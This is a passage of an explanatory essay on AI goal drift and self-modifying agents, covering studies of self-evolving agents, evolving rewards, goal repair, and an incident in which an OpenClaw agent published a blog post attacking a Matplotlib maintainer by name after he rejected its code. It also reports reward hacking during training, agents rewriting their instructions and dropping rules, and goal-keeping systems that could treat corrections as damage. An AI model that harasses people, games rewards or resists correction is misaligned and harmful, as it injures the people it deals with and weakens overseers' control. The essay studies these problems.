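The last two rows are hard to tell apart, since an agent that cares about emissions because of its training will also respond to evidence about them. The experimenters would need to know what the agent prefers when nobody has given it a goal. If it buys low-emission shares from the first quarter when free to choose, the later change probably reflects a preference it already had. They should also run the test with goals that training is unlikely to favour, such as investing in companies based in one of two similar towns. Finally, they should compare sound arguments for switching with irrelevant ones of the same length and tone, because an agent that revises its goal for a reason should respond mainly to the sound ones.

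A further test could give the agent an unfamiliar choice, such as picking an electricity supplier for the office. Its past share purchases give it no example to copy, so a preference for clean power would suggest that its goal had changed and not just its habits. The fund's owners could then tell the agent that they have read the same arguments and still want profit. If it goes back to pursuing profit, it may have been trying to do what the owners wanted all along and misjudged what that was.

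The test would also need more runs than most of these studies used. An agent that drifts in a quarter of its runs would still show no drift in about one of every 18 sets of 10 runs. Ruling out a drift rate of 5% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 60 runs without drift.

An agent that passed every check would have changed its goal for a reason, against its instruction and with no pattern to copy. Its training would still have shaped which reasons led it to change its goal, so its standard for revising goals would come from the developers' choice of training data and rewards, even if they had not foreseen the new goal.

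## AI systems that rewrite their own rewards, code or instructions

The agents in the drift tests could not edit the instructions people had given them. Other systems can rewrite their own instructions, memory or code, or the rewards that train them, and they keep each change in later work. Researchers who build such systems in a laboratory can save and test every version. People who run them at home often don't keep earlier versions, which makes it much harder to find out what changed and why.

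### What a self-evolving agent may alter

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that meets three conditions. Its changes are guided by some signal of success, such as a reward, a written critique or an outcome in its environment. The changes last beyond the current session. The agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step, although people may set outer limits.

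These conditions exclude many familiar systems. An agent that saves every conversation keeps its changes and needs no approval, but no measure of success guides those changes. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on people's ratings, improved towards a target and kept the improvement, but people controlled the process.

Lin and colleagues describe an agent at step $t$ by four parts that it might alter:

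$$\theta_t=(M_t,C_t,T_t,W_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,\tau_t,r_t)$$

$M$ is the model's parameters, and $C$ is the text it works from, such as prompts and memories. $T$ is its tools, and $W$ is its architecture, including the order in which its components run. The function $f$ uses the agent's recent activity $\tau$ and the feedback $r$ to produce the agent's next version.

An agent could rewrite all four parts and still serve a standard set by someone else, because the feedback can come from outside the agent. But Lin and colleagues also count "meta-objectives" as part of $W$, and note that parts of $f$ can belong to the agent too. Such an agent could rewrite the procedure that decides which rewrites to keep. It could then optimise a safety check inside $W$ like any other component. The laboratory systems described next do not go this far, because their builders keep control of the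 final test.

### A reward that changes during training

When developers train a language model to write stories or play a character, they have no single correct answer to check its responses against. A second model usually scores each response using a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain. As the trained model learns what earns points, the rubric may stop working. The trained model may find ways to score well without writing well, or make new kinds of mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover. Its responses may also all get nearly the same score, which gives it little to learn from.

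In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a training system that revises the reward as these problems appear. They argue that the scoring method matters as well as the criteria. In one test, they scored 20 pieces of writing that relied on invented authorities. The average score was 0.709 out of 1 from a scorer that rated overall quality, 0.958 from a checklist, and 0.423 from a scorer that deducted points for flaws.

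EvoRS therefore represents the whole reward system as a flow chart without loops, which Li and colleagues call a Reward-DAG:

$$D_t=(\mathcal V_t,\mathcal E_t,\Theta_t)$$

The nodes $\mathcal V$ compute scores, the connections $\mathcal E$ determine which scores feed into which calculations, and $\Theta$ contains the criteria, the scoring methods and the rules for combining scores. For example, if a quality node gives 0.8 to a story with invented statistics and 0.7 to an honest but duller one, and the chart has no other node, the first story gets the higher reward. If someone adds a flaw node that gives the first story 0.4 and the second 1, and a rule that multiplies each story's two scores, the rewards become 0.32 and 0.7.

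Training starts with a single quality node. Every five training steps, a designer agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores from each node. If it finds a problem, it proposes several altered charts. The system then scores the same recent responses with the current chart and with each alternative. It adopts the alternative that most consistently corrects the problem cases, as long as sound responses keep their rewards and the chart still distinguishes better from worse answers to the same request. If no alternative is better, it keeps the current chart. Bailey's update rule, by contrast, altered an Ent's rewards at every birth without first testing whether the change helped.

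"Self-evolving" describes the whole training system, in which one model revises the standard used to train another. The model being trained, the small Qwen3-4B, never edits its own reward.

| Reward during training | Writing score | Roleplay score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 60.0 |
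| EvoRS's final chart, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, revising only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, revising the whole chart | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In Li and colleagues' headline results, EvoRS raised the model's scores by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay compared with before training. Compared with training on the better fixed rubric, the gain was only about 0.5 points in writing but 5.7 in roleplay, where fixed rubrics had made the model slightly worse. Training on fixed rubrics also raised the rate of reward hacking in writing from 7.7% to about 14%, while EvoRS lowered it to 6.5%.

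The final scores are averages from three judges that were not used in training: GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. OpenAI made both GPT-5.6-Terra and the designer, so the two might have similar biases, but EvoRS ranked first with all three judges. Human readers might disagree with these rankings, since all the judges are language models.

When Li and colleagues used the final rubric from the beginning, it did about 5 points worse in roleplay, so EvoRS didn't succeed just by finding a better rubric. The most useful reward seems to depend on what the model has learned so far, much as the best reward for Singh and colleagues' simulated animals depended on the animals' limitations.

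The training system does revise an objective, because its reward function changes. A comparison on recent responses governs these changes, using rules and thresholds that Li and colleagues set in advance. GPT-5.4 also has some influence, because it decides which responses reveal a problem. Both the comparison and GPT-5.4's decisions serve the researchers' original purpose of improving the model's writing and roleplay.

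### Code judged by a benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a programming agent that revises its own code. The parameters of the language model it runs on stay fixed. The system tests each altered version on a set of programming problems, archives the ones that work, and derives later versions from them.

The system relies on test scores instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, which makes it practical but less certain. The agent can change how it reads files, plans repairs or edits its own program. The researchers chose the benchmark used to judge it, and no rewrite changes which problems are on the benchmark or what counts as solving them.

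### Whether agents keep what they learn

A working agent may get database questions one month and travel bookings the next, whereas a benchmark usually stays the same while the agent improves. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports how self-evolving agents cope with such changes in tasks. All the agents used the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with fixed parameters. Only the surrounding material, such as prompts, memories and control code, could change.

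Each agent worked through blocks of 50 training tasks and learned after each one only whether it had succeeded. Nobody told it when a new block began. Chen and colleagues built four sequences of blocks:

- **Topic.** The agent answers questions about three databases in turn, each with its own structure and conventions.
- **Workflow.** Users first leave out details that the agent must ask for. In the next block they supply everything, and unnecessary questions count against the agent.
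- **Environment.** The agent moves from science experiments in a text-based world to software tools and then to a database.
- **Combined.** Two database blocks come first, followed by the two workflow blocks.

After every block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on separate tasks of every kind. If $A[t,k]$ is its accuracy on kind $k$ after $t$ training tasks and $B_k$ is its accuracy at the start, they define plasticity and stability as

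$$P=\frac1K\sum_k\big(A[\tau_k,k]-B_k\big),\qquad S=-\frac1K\sum_k\big(I_k+F_k\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds and $\tau_k$ marks the end of the block on kind $k$. Plasticity is therefore how much the agent gains on each kind of task while practising it. Stability counts two losses. $I_k$ is how far accuracy falls below its starting level before the agent has practised that kind at all, and $F_k$ is how much the agent forgets after the block ends.

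| Method | What the agent can change | Gain at the end | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | a store of memories, from which it retrieves the closest match | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | a strategy section in its prompt | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | prompt, memory, skill files and control code | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

These are averages over the four sequences, in percentage points. All three methods helped overall, though none brought a clear benefit when only the topic changed. GEPA learned the most and lost the most. Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off between learning and retention, but the averages only partly fit this, because Meta-Harness learned less than ReasoningBank yet lost slightly more.

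Most accuracy figures come from 400 attempts at 50 tasks, so a difference of one or two points in a single sequence could be chance. The stability measure counts only losses, so random variation alone would make it slightly negative.

The changes in behaviour are clearer. In the workflow sequence, GEPA's agent learned to ask for missing details, and its accuracy on tasks that lacked them rose by 15.5 points. When a later block penalised unnecessary questions, the agent rewrote its instructions so that it would act at once. It then asked for clarification on 11.2% of incomplete requests, down from 29.8%, and its accuracy gain shrank to 2.5 points. In the combined sequence, Meta-Harness replaced a rule against guessing with an instruction to use its tools immediately, and its rate of asking fell from 60.8% to 8.5%.

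ReasoningBank doesn't change the prompt, but it had trouble with the same pair of workflows. The two kinds of request look so similar that, by the end, it retrieved a memory from the opposite workflow for 52% of the incomplete requests.

GEPA's agent did not always forget what it had learned. In the environment sequence, it kept all six of its sections about science experiments word for word and added new ones. In the combined sequence, it condensed seven sections about databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters, and its gain on one of the two databases then disappeared.

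An agent that switches from "ask first" to "act at once" has changed its means but not what it values. It was pursuing success on the current task throughout, as defined by the benchmarks the researchers chose. But an agent that keeps rewriting a shared set of instructions may drop a line that no recent task has rewarded, without deciding against it. If that line expressed a goal, the loss would be goal drift. Chen and colleagues tested know-how, so whether safety rules disappear in the same way has yet to be tested.

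### Can a deleted value grow back?

One way to guard against such losses is to build a system that restores its goals when something damages them. *Goals That Grow Back*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed a way to measure how well a system can do this in July 2026. His earlier *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* dealt with changes that a system makes deliberately. The new proposal also covers unintended changes, such as forgetting and corrupted files.

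Goertzel starts by imagining that someone deletes the sentence that expresses an AI system's goal. If the goal existed only in that sentence, the system loses it. A person's honesty is also present in her habits, her relationships and her memories of how lying has hurt her, and these could restore the value if one part of it were lost. Goertzel says that a system possesses a goal if its ordinary activity would rebuild both the goal and its control over behaviour after a deletion.

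He pictures a dial that reads zero when the goal is secure and rises as the memories that support it disappear or the goal loses its influence on decisions. If the system possesses the goal, its normal operation turns the dial back down, and damage raises the dial only in proportion to the damage's severity.

Whether a goal survives many small changes then depends on how fast the system repairs itself. Suppose each round of changes and damage raises the dial by 1. If the system can repair up to 1.5 between rounds, the reading never goes above 1. If it can repair only 0.8, the reading climbs by 0.2 a round and reaches 10 after 50 rounds, although no single round looks alarming. Goertzel wants a checkpoint that compares the likely disruption from each proposed change with the system's current capacity for repair, because a change that is safe for a healthy system might be unsafe for one that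 is still recovering.

By his account, an accompanying paper proves that total drift stays bounded when repair outpaces disruption. It also proves that neither checkpoints nor repair is enough alone, because even a perfect checkpoint can't stop gradual wear, and a single large approved change can overwhelm even good repair. These results are conditional, and they don't show whether any existing system meets the conditions.

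Goertzel proposes testing whether an agent's goal can recover from damage. Researchers would copy the agent into a sandbox, delete the statement of the goal, erase memories that support it or cut its links to action, and time the recovery. The goal's "regenerative depth" would be the most damage it can recover from. Researchers would then check whether this measurement predicts how the agent responds to kinds of damage left out of the first tests.

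Goertzel describes these experiments as still to come, so his claim that his own OmegaClaw agents can possess goals, and that agents built with OpenClaw, a different system, can do so to a much lesser degree, is a conjecture. His suggestion that a well-tuned system should feel joy with a "bittersweet tinge" when it changes came out of conversations with his agents. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he also describes an agent that read a mathematical paper on honesty, related it to its own past behaviour and modified itself. This anecdote doesn't show whether any of the agent's values survived the modification.

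Goertzel also claims that most present-day AI systems would lose a goal if someone deleted it from the prompt. That is plausible if the goal appears only in the prompt. But the coding agents in the drift tests tended to favour privacy even when instructed against it, so a value learned in training can remain after the prompt no longer states it.

A reader's comment under the post raises a more serious problem. The dial registers any movement away from the current goal, whether it is damage or a justified revision. A system with a deeply held but mistaken value might therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the mistaken value. Realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' model also resist correction, though for a different reason.

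Goertzel accepts that goals should sometimes change, and notes that at 18 he planned never to have children and now has five. But his checkpoint compares disruption and repair, neither of which depends on whether the new goal is better. That comparison is the governing criterion, and the developers set it when they choose the core values, write the repair rules and decide what counts as recovery. His experiments could address this by adding a condition in which the agent gets good evidence that its value was mistaken. If the agent restored the old value as quickly as it does after a deletion, it would be treating the correction as damage.

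### An instruction file the agent may edit

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets people run language-model agents on their own computers. Each agent has a plain-text file called SOUL.md that describes its character and how it should behave. According to one published example, the agent starts each session fresh and its files are its memory. The example ends with the words "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

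A single edit to such a file can affect every later session, even though the model hasn't changed. The agent is asked in the published file to tell its user about any edit, but isn't required to get permission. The file also has no benchmark for edits to meet, and no test for them to pass like the one in EvoRS. An edit lasts until the agent or its owner changes it again, so whether it stays depends on little more than the model's judgement and the owner's tolerance. The project's developers invited the edits, the model's makers shaped its judgement through training, and the owner decides how closely to watch.

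It is therefore debatable whether such an agent is self-evolving in Lin and colleagues' sense, which requires a signal of success to guide the changes. But their study includes OpenClaw as an "evolution-augmented" system.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed the submission. As PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains, the task was open only to human contributors.

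The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The post accused him of prejudice and used personal information from the internet to argue that he was better than this. The agent later published an apology.

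In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh used records from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have sent it an instruction during that time.

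The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's account and the agent's SOUL.md in a further post, also available in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment". The agent was meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and recalled telling the agent afterwards only to act more professionally.

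Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The operator is anonymous, nobody has verified the account, and the only activity logs available are the agent's public actions on GitHub.

### Who wrote the file?

The agent's SOUL.md makes the attack easier to understand. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and not let people or other AIs intimidate it. The file's "only real rule" begins with an instruction not to be an asshole. In his earlier post, Shambaugh had wondered whether the agent's hostility could have emerged through "recursive self-editing of its goals".

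The public record doesn't establish that the agent wrote any particular line of this file. The clues point in different directions:

| Part of the file | Evidence about its origin |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The grammatical error suggests a person wrote it. |
| The line on free speech | It misspells "amendment", which also suggests a person, but the operator doesn't know when it was added or changed. |
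| "Don't stand down" | The operator doesn't know when this was added or changed either. |
| The invitation to update the file | According to Shambaugh, OpenClaw's default file also tells the agent to modify it. |

Shambaugh notes that many other lines resemble AI writing. This is weak evidence of self-editing, because the operator could have used a chatbot to draft them, and text from the default file might read the same way. The operator also had a reason to play down any part in writing the more aggressive lines. The agent's own post about the file, which says "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," doesn't settle the question.

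Earlier versions of the file might have settled the question. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator shared only one version. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. If the earlier versions existed only there, they are probably gone.

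Even a complete history could be hard to interpret. The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so it might have picked up a line from someone else's post. The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a change in the agent's behaviour might not mean its file had changed.

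If the agent added "Don't stand down" itself, it gave more weight to winning disputes, perhaps at the expense of getting along with maintainers. That would be a small revision of its goals, similar to the warehouse robot's higher near-miss penalty. Its main task of fixing scientific software could have stayed the same, and the attack could have been a misguided attempt to get its code accepted. If the operator wrote the line, the agent was following a priority that a person had given it.

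Researchers could still test how much the file mattered by running many copies of an agent, some with the default file, some with the published file, and some with the published file minus the two lines of unknown date, and having a mock project reject each copy's code. They would need to repeat the test with several models, because nobody has published which one was running at the time. The results could show whether those lines make an attack more likely, but not who wrote them. To find out who wrote such lines in a future agent's file, the agent's owner would have to save every version of the file where the agent can't edit it, along with the messages and web pages the agent had read before each change.
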